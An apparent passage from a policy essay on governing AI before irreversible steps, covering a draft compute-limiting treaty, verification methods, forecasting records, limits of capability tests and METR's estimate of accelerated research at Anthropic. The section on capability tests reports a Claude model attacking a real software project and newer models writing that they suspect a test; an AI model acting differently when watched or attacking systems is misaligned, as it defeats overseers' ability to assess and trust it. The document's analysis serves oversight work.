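| Owning connected AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only in declared and monitored sites |

The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues begins at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. Scher and colleagues set it this low because no one knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a limit below what states already have.

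Under the draft treaty, people could keep using existing models, including those with published weights, which nobody could recall. The separate limit of 10²³ operations is meant to stop developers from greatly improving these models. The treaty's technical body could also permit larger runs for purposes it judged safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

Under the treaty, each country would have 120 days to find its larger groups of chips and move them into declared sites, and would then update its register at least every 90 days. A council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the treaty, and each could veto decisions. Before any run above 10²² operations, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve it in writing on site. They would check the code against a list of permitted methods. The technical body could pause a run that showed worrying abilities.

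The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. At their theoretical top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take around a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, the level of a banned training run. At a more realistic half speed, the banned run would take about four years. The chip limit gives weaker protection against improvements to existing models, because the same chips could reach 10²³ operations in about ten weeks at top speed, or five months at half speed. A small group could break that rule without owning enough chips to attract inspectors.

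Better methods would let a small group achieve even more with the same chips, so the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea", but they think limits on computing would otherwise fail. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence work and protected whistleblowers. This is the part of the treaty least like the weapons agreements, because ideas can spread in conversation without producing anything inspectors could count or weigh, as they can with missiles or plutonium.

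Scher and colleagues want to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. They do not expect governments to accept the treaty now, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with openness and trust-building measures. They admit that the treaty would sacrifice useful abilities, end the American lead in AI and create powers that governments could abuse. They also say that a precedent shows only that states can adopt such a measure, not that it would work for AI.

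### How states could check each other's training

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines how one state could confirm that another was obeying such rules without seeing its secret models. It draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It divides the problem into checking that a state described its declared computing accurately and checking that it did no large-scale computing in secret.

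Both tasks resemble the IAEA's work with plutonium. Inspectors can rerun a small part of a declared training run on computers they trust and see whether they get the same result. They can also compare the total declared work with the amount the chips must have done, as estimated from measurements such as power use. Suppose the readings from a data centre imply 10²⁴ operations in a month, but the owner has declared only 7 × 10²³. The undeclared 3 × 10²³ would be three times the draft treaty's limit on further training of an existing model.

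Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to collect evidence, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat safely.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
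| Physical sensors | Power meters and other instruments estimate how much computing the chips have done | Technical problems remain, and analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Skilled liars may go undetected |
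| National intelligence | Each state uses its own agents and electronic surveillance | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

States could fairly quickly set up the methods that rely on people, but the technical ones could probably be evaded until researchers had made substantial progress. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified and conclude that states could eventually be confident in these checks. But engineers have not yet built or tested many of the devices.

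The paper concerns projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running at half speed for two months would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the threshold for the draft treaty's ban. A thousand chips could reach the threshold in a little over three weeks. The methods might also work on smaller projects, but the paper does not show this, and a government drafting a treaty would have to choose between a lower limit and one it could check more reliably.

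Checking that states obey a rule also doesn't show that the rule makes anyone safer. Baker and colleagues give the example of proving that a developer trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations. Even if the proof were perfect, the model could still be dangerous if lawmakers had set the limit too high. The 150-kiloton limit had a similar weakness, since both countries could obey it and still develop new warheads below it. None of the six methods would prove that a state had deleted every copy of a finished model.

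### Whether AI is too unlike a weapon

Some critics think the comparison with arms control is mistaken. NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose technology, and states compete over the chips, factories and skilled people needed to produce it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar case and favors building on bodies such as those that set standards for aircraft and telecommunications.

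AI can be limited even though it is a general-purpose technology. Chemistry is one too, and the Chemical Weapons Convention left most of the chemical industry alone. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states a century ago regulated submarines and bombers without trying to ban the internal combustion engine. Several of those agreements failed because of how armies came to fight, not because the weapons were hard to define.

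The objection is stronger against a limit on training. A chemical company can give up nerve gas and go on making chlorine, but the training that gives a general model its dangerous abilities also gives it useful ones, so a cap on compute sacrifices both. Scher and colleagues accept that loss because they think the alternative may be extinction. A government that thought the danger was much lower would have reason to prefer a use rule, or a cap on only the largest training runs.

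Critics also object that models are much easier to copy than bombs. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can withhold, and *AI Frontiers* argues that AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced ones to China, and the few companies that now dominate production will not always dominate it. In reply, Lamberth and Scharre argue that limits on chips can work even if some are smuggled, because a violator has to gather a great many in one project. Fifty smuggled chips would not be enough for a frontier laboratory. NIPP's own list of what states compete over includes chips and the factories that make them, and inspectors can count both.

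This reply works only before training. In 2023, Lamberth and Scharre noted that open equivalents of two leading models had appeared within 14 and 15 months, and the gap has since shortened. A treaty on AI may also have to succeed more completely than any weapons treaty has. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb, and each of them has reason to keep its designs secret. But if one country published a dangerous AI model, people everywhere would have it. Lamberth and Scharre reasonably count partial success as valuable for most weapons. It would be worth much less for AI, although it could still delay the first dangerous model.

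Private companies build most advanced AI, while governments ordered most of the weapons that earlier treaties limited. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can still cover private industry. Each state must ensure that toxic chemicals are made, transferred and used only for peaceful purposes, according to *Information About the Convention*, published by India's authority for the convention (NACWC). The United States passed a law to apply this requirement to its own companies, according to Scher and colleagues. But AI companies would fight a limit much harder, because training better models is central to what they sell, whereas nerve gas was a negligible part of the chemical industry's business.

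*AI Frontiers* also argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while a better AI model brings a gradual advantage. A gradual advantage gives every state a reason to train a slightly better model than a treaty allows, and makes each small violation look harmless. The article concedes that superintelligence might be different if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but regards superintelligence as unproven.

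The political objections may be the hardest to answer. NIPP suspects that China favours restraint because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. A treaty that bound both countries equally would partly meet this concern, but only with checks that both trusted. States have created few such checks recently. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

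A companion article from AMC Insights (2026) finds that agreements among many states have weaker verification than those between two, even for equally dangerous weapons. This somewhat supports starting with the United States and China, as the draft treaty does. The two could inspect each other closely, but would still have to deal with every other country that could train a dangerous model.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

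The main UN negotiations about AI in war concern autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which states added the laser ban. Its 128 parties work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) has already done much of the preparatory work. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft it has only provisionally accepted, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. According to a UN transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026.

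The parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states pushed for a binding agreement, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. On November 21 the conference compromised. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that only then will states decide whether to make it binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for blocking formal treaty negotiations, while Jurist also names the United States.

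The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The draft describes what a weapon "can" do, but for AI it would work as a use rule. Software that recognises vehicles might be harmless in a car park but fall under the rule once an army connected it to a missile. The developer could still train and publish the model. The rule would also fill part of the gap in the EU's AI Act, which excludes military systems.

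Compliance with limits on autonomous weapons would be hard to check. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one, and that an army could change the software after inspectors left. For example, it could show them a drone that waits for an operator's approval, then remove that step the next day. One solution Lamberth and Scharre discuss is to ban a whole class of visible objects, such as all small armed drones, whether or not a human controls them. Armies would have to give up remotely piloted versions too. Cold War treaties similarly limited types of missile without trying to establish which ones carried nuclear warheads.

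Legal force may matter less than the campaigners hope. Lamberth and Scharre find that some informal agreements have held while some binding ones have collapsed, because states comply mainly out of fear that their rivals will retaliate in kind. A voluntary text could work if armies expected retaliation and could detect violations. But the talks will last until the end of 2028, giving armies time to build autonomous weapons into their forces and come to rely on them. The consensus rule will still apply to the finished draft, so any of the 128 parties will be able to block a binding version.

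## Why the critical points are hard to locate in advance

The UN's expert group at least has a draft description of the weapons that states may restrict. Legislators who want a rule to apply before an irreversible step in AI development must first define the dangerous ability. They must also forecast roughly when a model will have it, measure whether a particular model does, and recognise in time to act that a model has gained it. A government could agree on a precise definition but have no test for the ability, or have a good test but run it only after the developer has published the weights.

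### Defining the dangerous ability

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Their proposals often define AGI by its outcome, as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 forum post, objects that such a ban cannot take effect until the damage is done. The words "could lead to" do not really solve this, because a prosecutor would have to prove what a system might do, and the definition does not specify which facts about the system would prove it.

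The lawyer would instead ban the abilities that make such a catastrophe possible. The post's examples are autonomous replication, acquiring resources on a large scale and systematic deception. A developer would be liable for building a system with these abilities even if it meant no harm and nobody got hurt. Other laws already work this way. European data protection law lets regulators fine a company for inadequate security before anyone has broken in, and American export controls penalise supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended.

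The lawyer argues against relying on courts to interpret a vague AGI ban the way they interpret other vague laws. In the lawyer's view, society can absorb a wrong verdict in a manslaughter case but not an AGI ban that companies mostly avoid, as multinationals legally avoid most of their taxes. The post expects legislators to copy the EU AI Act, whose bans rely mainly on fines and leave companies free to develop a forbidden system internally. That criticism is fair, but the post goes too far in claiming that the bans apply only once harm is measurable, since they forbid selling such a system as well as using it.

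Precise limits invite evasion too, as with the missiles advertised at ranges of 280 and 290 km. But "systematic deception" has no unit of measurement, unlike the lawyer's examples of good definitions, such as the 8 kg of plutonium that nuclear inspectors use. A legislature that banned it would have to decide how many false statements in a thousand tasks count as systematic, whether a model that bluffs at poker on a user's instructions is deceiving anyone, and whether the ban covers a model that deceives only after someone removes its safeguards. Each decision would change which models are legal, and no physical constant determines the right answer.

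In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, the legal scholar Frazier (2025) proposes concentrating regulation on novel abilities, meaning those that let people do harm that was previously impossible or open only to a few well-resourced groups. The ability to help people without scientific training design a pathogen would qualify, but AI-generated fake videos would not, because they are a cheaper and more convincing form of an old deception. Existing law would cover everything else, which would spare makers of tutoring and scheduling software a lot of paperwork.

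Privacy is Frazier's borderline case. AI systems can infer depression from the way someone writes, or pregnancy from what someone buys, before that person has told anybody. Frazier considers this a real leap because the system creates personal data that nobody agreed to share. But he accepts that reasonable people might call it a worse version of an old problem, so he offers the distinction as a guide to where regulators should look, not as a rigid classification. A statute triggered by the classification would need a more precise line, because a developer has to know which side its model is on.

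A test of novelty can also miss a danger that grows gradually. If each new model makes a certain attack 30% cheaper, no single model is a leap, but after six of them the attack costs about 12% of what it did at first. Frazier's examples of controls, by contrast, cover too much. They include supervised access to systems that can predict how proteins fold, and drug researchers need those systems for ordinary work.

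Combinations of abilities make the drafting even harder. If legislators list ten abilities that might matter, there are 45 possible pairs and 120 groups of three. They could name the few combinations they fear most, such as autonomous replication, but they would have to guess which others to leave out. The abilities also need not be in one system, as Ball and Ramakrishnan show with an example of two models that are each safe but dangerous together.

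### The forecasting record

Even with an agreed definition, a legislature needs some idea of how long it has, and recent forecasts would have misled it. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI. The public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

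Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. They reached 94% by September.

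Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose even faster. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A rule that legislators had timed for when models became good at research mathematics could easily have taken effect too late.

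People who study AI progress for a living were also surprised. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had not expected AI to speed up AI research substantially. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In November, METR estimated it at about 2 times.

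This does not mean that people also underestimate the dangers. Revenue and mathematics scores measure success, and the trial with 153 novices showed that strong test results do not necessarily produce practical skill in a laboratory. The record is also short, at eighteen months, and forecasters who now correct for having underestimated the pace of progress might overestimate it.

Progress also appears fairly regular when many abilities are measured together. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. A jump on one benchmark moves such an index only a little, so the index is easier to predict than the score on any single test. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. A regulator might hope to use the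 trend to predict when a model will become dangerous.

Locating a critical point in advance would require knowing which score is dangerous. Two experts who agreed that the best score rises by 14 points a year could still disagree by a year about when the danger begins. The best score in November was 174, so an expert who thought the danger began at 180 would expect it about 5 months later, while one who thought it began at 194 would expect it about 17 months later.

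A smooth average can also hide a sharp change in an outcome that depends on many steps. AISI's simulated company network takes 32 steps to attack. If a model has the same chance of succeeding at each step and gets only one try, its chance of completing the attack changes as follows.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
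| 99% | 72% |

The first column improves modestly and steadily, while the second rises more than twentyfold. The actual curve would look different because real attackers can retry a failed step. Forecasters could still predict the second column if they knew the number of steps and the success rate at each. They know both for a simulated network because its designers chose the steps. Nobody has such a list of steps for an AI system taking over a large share of the internet's computers, for example.

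Totals can also mislead when their parts grow at different rates. In an earlier post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it grew. Someone who saw only the total might have looked for a breakthrough across the whole industry.

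In its first safety policy, Anthropic tried to allow for uncertain forecasts by calling for tests that would give a warning while models were still a sixfold increase in scale away from a threshold. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish this margin, that it could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques, and that it had used rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while progress was smooth, but noted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

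### What a capability test can show

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have found the way to make it succeed. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting the best performance out of a model, and even experienced teams do it incompletely. In the same 2024 notes, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had not used basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering, or letting it try several times and keeping the best result.

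Repeated attempts alone can make a model much more likely to succeed at a task. A model that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. The 65% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked, but a tester who reports the average will record only 10%.

People also keep finding ways to get more from a finished model. They connect it to better software, give it a longer working memory, or have many copies divide up a task. A test before release therefore shows only the minimum the model will be able to do a year later. The developer can repeat the tests when a new tool appears, but it can do little about the results if it has already published the weights.

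Some models write during a test that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a scenario in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. When AISI replayed it, newer Claude models attacked less and more often wrote that they were in a test. They may have been better behaved, or they may have suspected they were being watched, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of attacks alone.

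Quick tests also stop being informative once models pass them. Anthropic (2026) described this problem for biology when it rewrote its safety policy in February. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue convincingly that their risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory study to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It called this situation a "zone of ambiguity" and said that pre-set capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected.

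In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The best model scores 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, so the test can hardly distinguish it from a better one. Testers can write longer and harder tasks, but to compare models with people, they also have to find skilled people and pay them to spend days on each task.

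Legislators who make such tests compulsory may be requiring something that nobody knows how to do. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) makes this criticism of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. The framework would require CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before release for risks involving cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement. It would also replace state laws on the same risks.

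Khan objects that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and no agreed method even for cyber and weapons abilities. CAISI would develop the methods later, together with the companies it was measuring. The framework also never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Such gaps can last for years. Khan notes that officials still had no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a law on reporting incidents that affect critical infrastructure.

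Without the missing methods, the check before release would have little force. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. Khan worries most about the order in which the parts would take effect. Congress can override state laws in a day, but building the tests and training the assessors will take years. California's SB 53 is already in force, so overriding it could leave less regulation than before in the meantime. This is a strong objection to overriding the states early, but a weaker one to the parts of the framework that need no new science, such as publishing safety frameworks and reports, which Khan calls the most ready to adopt.

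Khan also argues that a duty to monitor recursive self-improvement cannot bind anyone until someone can measure that improvement. Within five months, METR had produced a rough measurement at Anthropic, which was precise enough to alarm people but probably not for a court to rely on.

### Recognising accelerated research at Anthropic

Barnett warns that governments may recognize a point of no return only after passing it. Anthropic faces a similar problem with the threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. That threshold matters for irreversible steps because nobody can undiscover a training method, and faster research leaves less time to prepare for every later step.

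Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that a single year brings the improvement that would take two at the baseline pace. Several further conditions apply to the doubling:

- The company must "observe or expect" it.
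- The baseline is both the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

An earlier wording, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant overall progress. The difference is much larger than it sounds, and a calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) helps explain why.

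A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. These two factors multiply, so their growth rates add. If each normally contributes half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to double, since 0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2. If methods normally contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for further uncertainty.

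Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work done. Researchers must therefore do 4 to 9 times as much work to make discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers may now need to be about 10 times as productive to keep overall progress at twice its old pace.

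Under the same assumptions, if AI doubled researchers' productivity, methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2), and overall progress would be only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as before. The threshold would therefore have applied much earlier under the reading that Anthropic rejected. The numbers depend on Cotra's simple model, but almost any model in which computing also matters would show a gap between the two readings.

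According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive. This fits the estimate surprisingly well but is weak support for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's case on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

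### METR's estimate

METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. They reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which it used to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

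| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, making the later improvement look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did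 not explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

This evidence doesn't really show whether an estimate of 1.9 meets a threshold of 2, because the interval extends well to both sides of the threshold. METR also measured well-specified tasks, whose answers are easy to check, while the threshold concerns capabilities as a whole. The baselines differ too. METR compared the recent pace with an average over 19 months, whereas Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If that pace was 20% above the average, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. If a law used the same threshold, each side in a lawsuit could argue for the method that favored it.

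Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She also argues that the speed-up could feed on itself, and that a naive extrapolation would then imply superintelligence within a year. METR's failure to find a bottleneck makes this harder to dismiss. But the extrapolation assumes that researchers can keep increasing their output even if the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, which may not be true.

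### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's own account changed several times within a few months, as Zinner traces through its filings with the US securities regulator.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| August | Leading indicators point to acceleration by less than a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | It may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has occurred |
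| November 2 | This has already happened to it in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | It has met the threshold, based on expected models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. The November 2 entry matters most to anyone who hopes to regulate at the critical moment. The company missed an acceleration while it was happening, even though it had better information about its own research than any government could expect to have.

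Critical points are hard to locate in advance partly because benchmark scores reflect research done months earlier. If a company needs six months of scores to be sure that its pace has doubled, by then it will have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. Letting the company act on what it expects avoids this delay, which is a good reason to include the word "expect" in the policy.

The public August report also made the situation look clearer than Anthropic thought it was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public version stated that AI had not yet accelerated research by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that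 one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It said the public version had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15, the date the report covers, was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that they had not. The dispute is fairly narrow, but a regulator would probably have acted differently in August if given the estimate "less than 2" rather than "about 2, possibly more".

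Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans include keeping records of all critical AI development, using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems, doing more ambitious security research, and checking its models' aims more systematically. Its conditional promise to delay development could now become relevant, but only if clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon reach the same point.

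### What outsiders could check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research might help rivals do the same. It also means that the evidence becomes harder to publish as the danger grows.

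METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. The result is an uneven public record.

| Question | What METR examined | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Are released models improving faster? | Test scores | The scores, and independent tests of the same models |
| Do unreleased models continue the trend? | Internal test scores | Some published points, but not the models |
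| Is AI the main cause? | Internal data and interviews | METR's estimate, without most of the reasons |
| Will something slow the research down? | Evidence on possible bottlenecks | METR's conclusion, without the analysis |
| How capable will the next models be? | Anthropic's forecasts | Nothing |

Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no change in the general rate of progress. That conclusion is much harder to defend when unreleased internal models are included. An outsider who tracked only released models could therefore have missed the acceleration despite using a correct method and accurate data.

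Outsiders can try to infer what companies don't disclose. Kwa, for example, used figures Anthropic had published about its code to estimate how much faster its researchers were working, but others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. More code can mean more discoveries or just more failed experiments, and the published totals don't distinguish between them.

METR is a partial check because its staff saw much of what the public could not. But they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, and they report that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Releasing all of that evidence would let more people assess it but might not settle how to interpret it.

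The determination of November 10 is harder to check than METR's estimate because it depends on forecasts, the kind of evidence the public knows least about. A rule's trigger has to be observable, and outsiders cannot observe what a company expects. Anthropic was about to sell shares and had good reason to disclose risks to investors. If a law had imposed a costly halt at the same threshold, the company would have had a reason to forecast less acceleration. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the company recognised the threshold in good time or, as METR considers plausible, almost four months late.

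## How to set a trigger when the danger level is uncertain

A regulator can act before a danger begins without knowing exactly where it begins. Engineers who can only estimate what load would break a bridge post a limit well below their estimate. A legislature can do the same for an AI capability. How far below the estimate it should go depends on how fast models improve, how long a response takes and how inaccurate the tests are:

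trigger = estimated danger level − (rate of progress × time needed to respond) − measurement error

Suppose experts think a certain danger begins at a score of 190 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the government needs six months to respond. The best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so models would gain about 7 points in that time. Epoch AI's scores for recent leading models also have a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way. For example, it gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The trigger is therefore 190 − 7 − 3 = 180.

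If the rate of progress doubles, models gain 14 points in the same six months and the trigger falls to 173. The best model had already reached 174 in November 2026, so the response should have begun by then.

A doubling of the pace is quite possible. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the pace nearly doubled after April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. From Fable 5's score in June 2026 to the November record, the top score also rose at a rate of about 28 points a year, though five months is a short period and Epoch may have recalculated its scale in between.

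The response time matters as much as the pace.

| Time needed to respond | Trigger at 14 points a year | Trigger at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 186 | 185 |
| 3 months | 183.5 | 180 |
| 6 months | 180 | 173 |
| 1 year | 173 | 159 |
| 2 years | 159 | 131 |

A government that needed two years to negotiate a treaty should have started when models reached 159, in April 2026. At the doubled pace, it should have started at 131, which models passed in September 2024. But a government that cuts its response time from six months to three can keep the trigger at 180 even if the pace of progress doubles.

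### What a real rule would have to measure

The danger level of 190 is made up, and Epoch AI did not build the index for setting triggers. Epoch calls absolute scores "meaningless by themselves" and intends them only for comparing models. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores can shift whenever it adds new results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but Epoch later gave it as 169. That 3-point change is as large as the example's entire allowance for measurement error.

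A general score also hides the differences that matter to a regulator. Lee puts Astra at 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low overall and still be very capable in its field. That field could be biology. High scores do not guarantee practical ability either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

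A trigger is also harder to apply to unreleased models. Anthropic tracks them on its own version of the index, but the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that those scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A rule that applies before internal use would need a measure that outsiders could run inside the company.

A real rule would therefore use the formula with a narrower measure, such as how much of a simulated cyberattack a model can complete. The measure also needs to be hard enough that models stay well below full marks. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, uses a simple model to estimate how precisely one benchmark result reveals a model's general score. A result of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath gives that score to within 0.75 points, while a result of 95% gives it only to within 4. The post's author warns against taking the exact curves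 seriously, but any test becomes less precise as models approach full marks, so a regulator who kept using the same test would have to keep lowering the trigger.

### Advice on where to set limits

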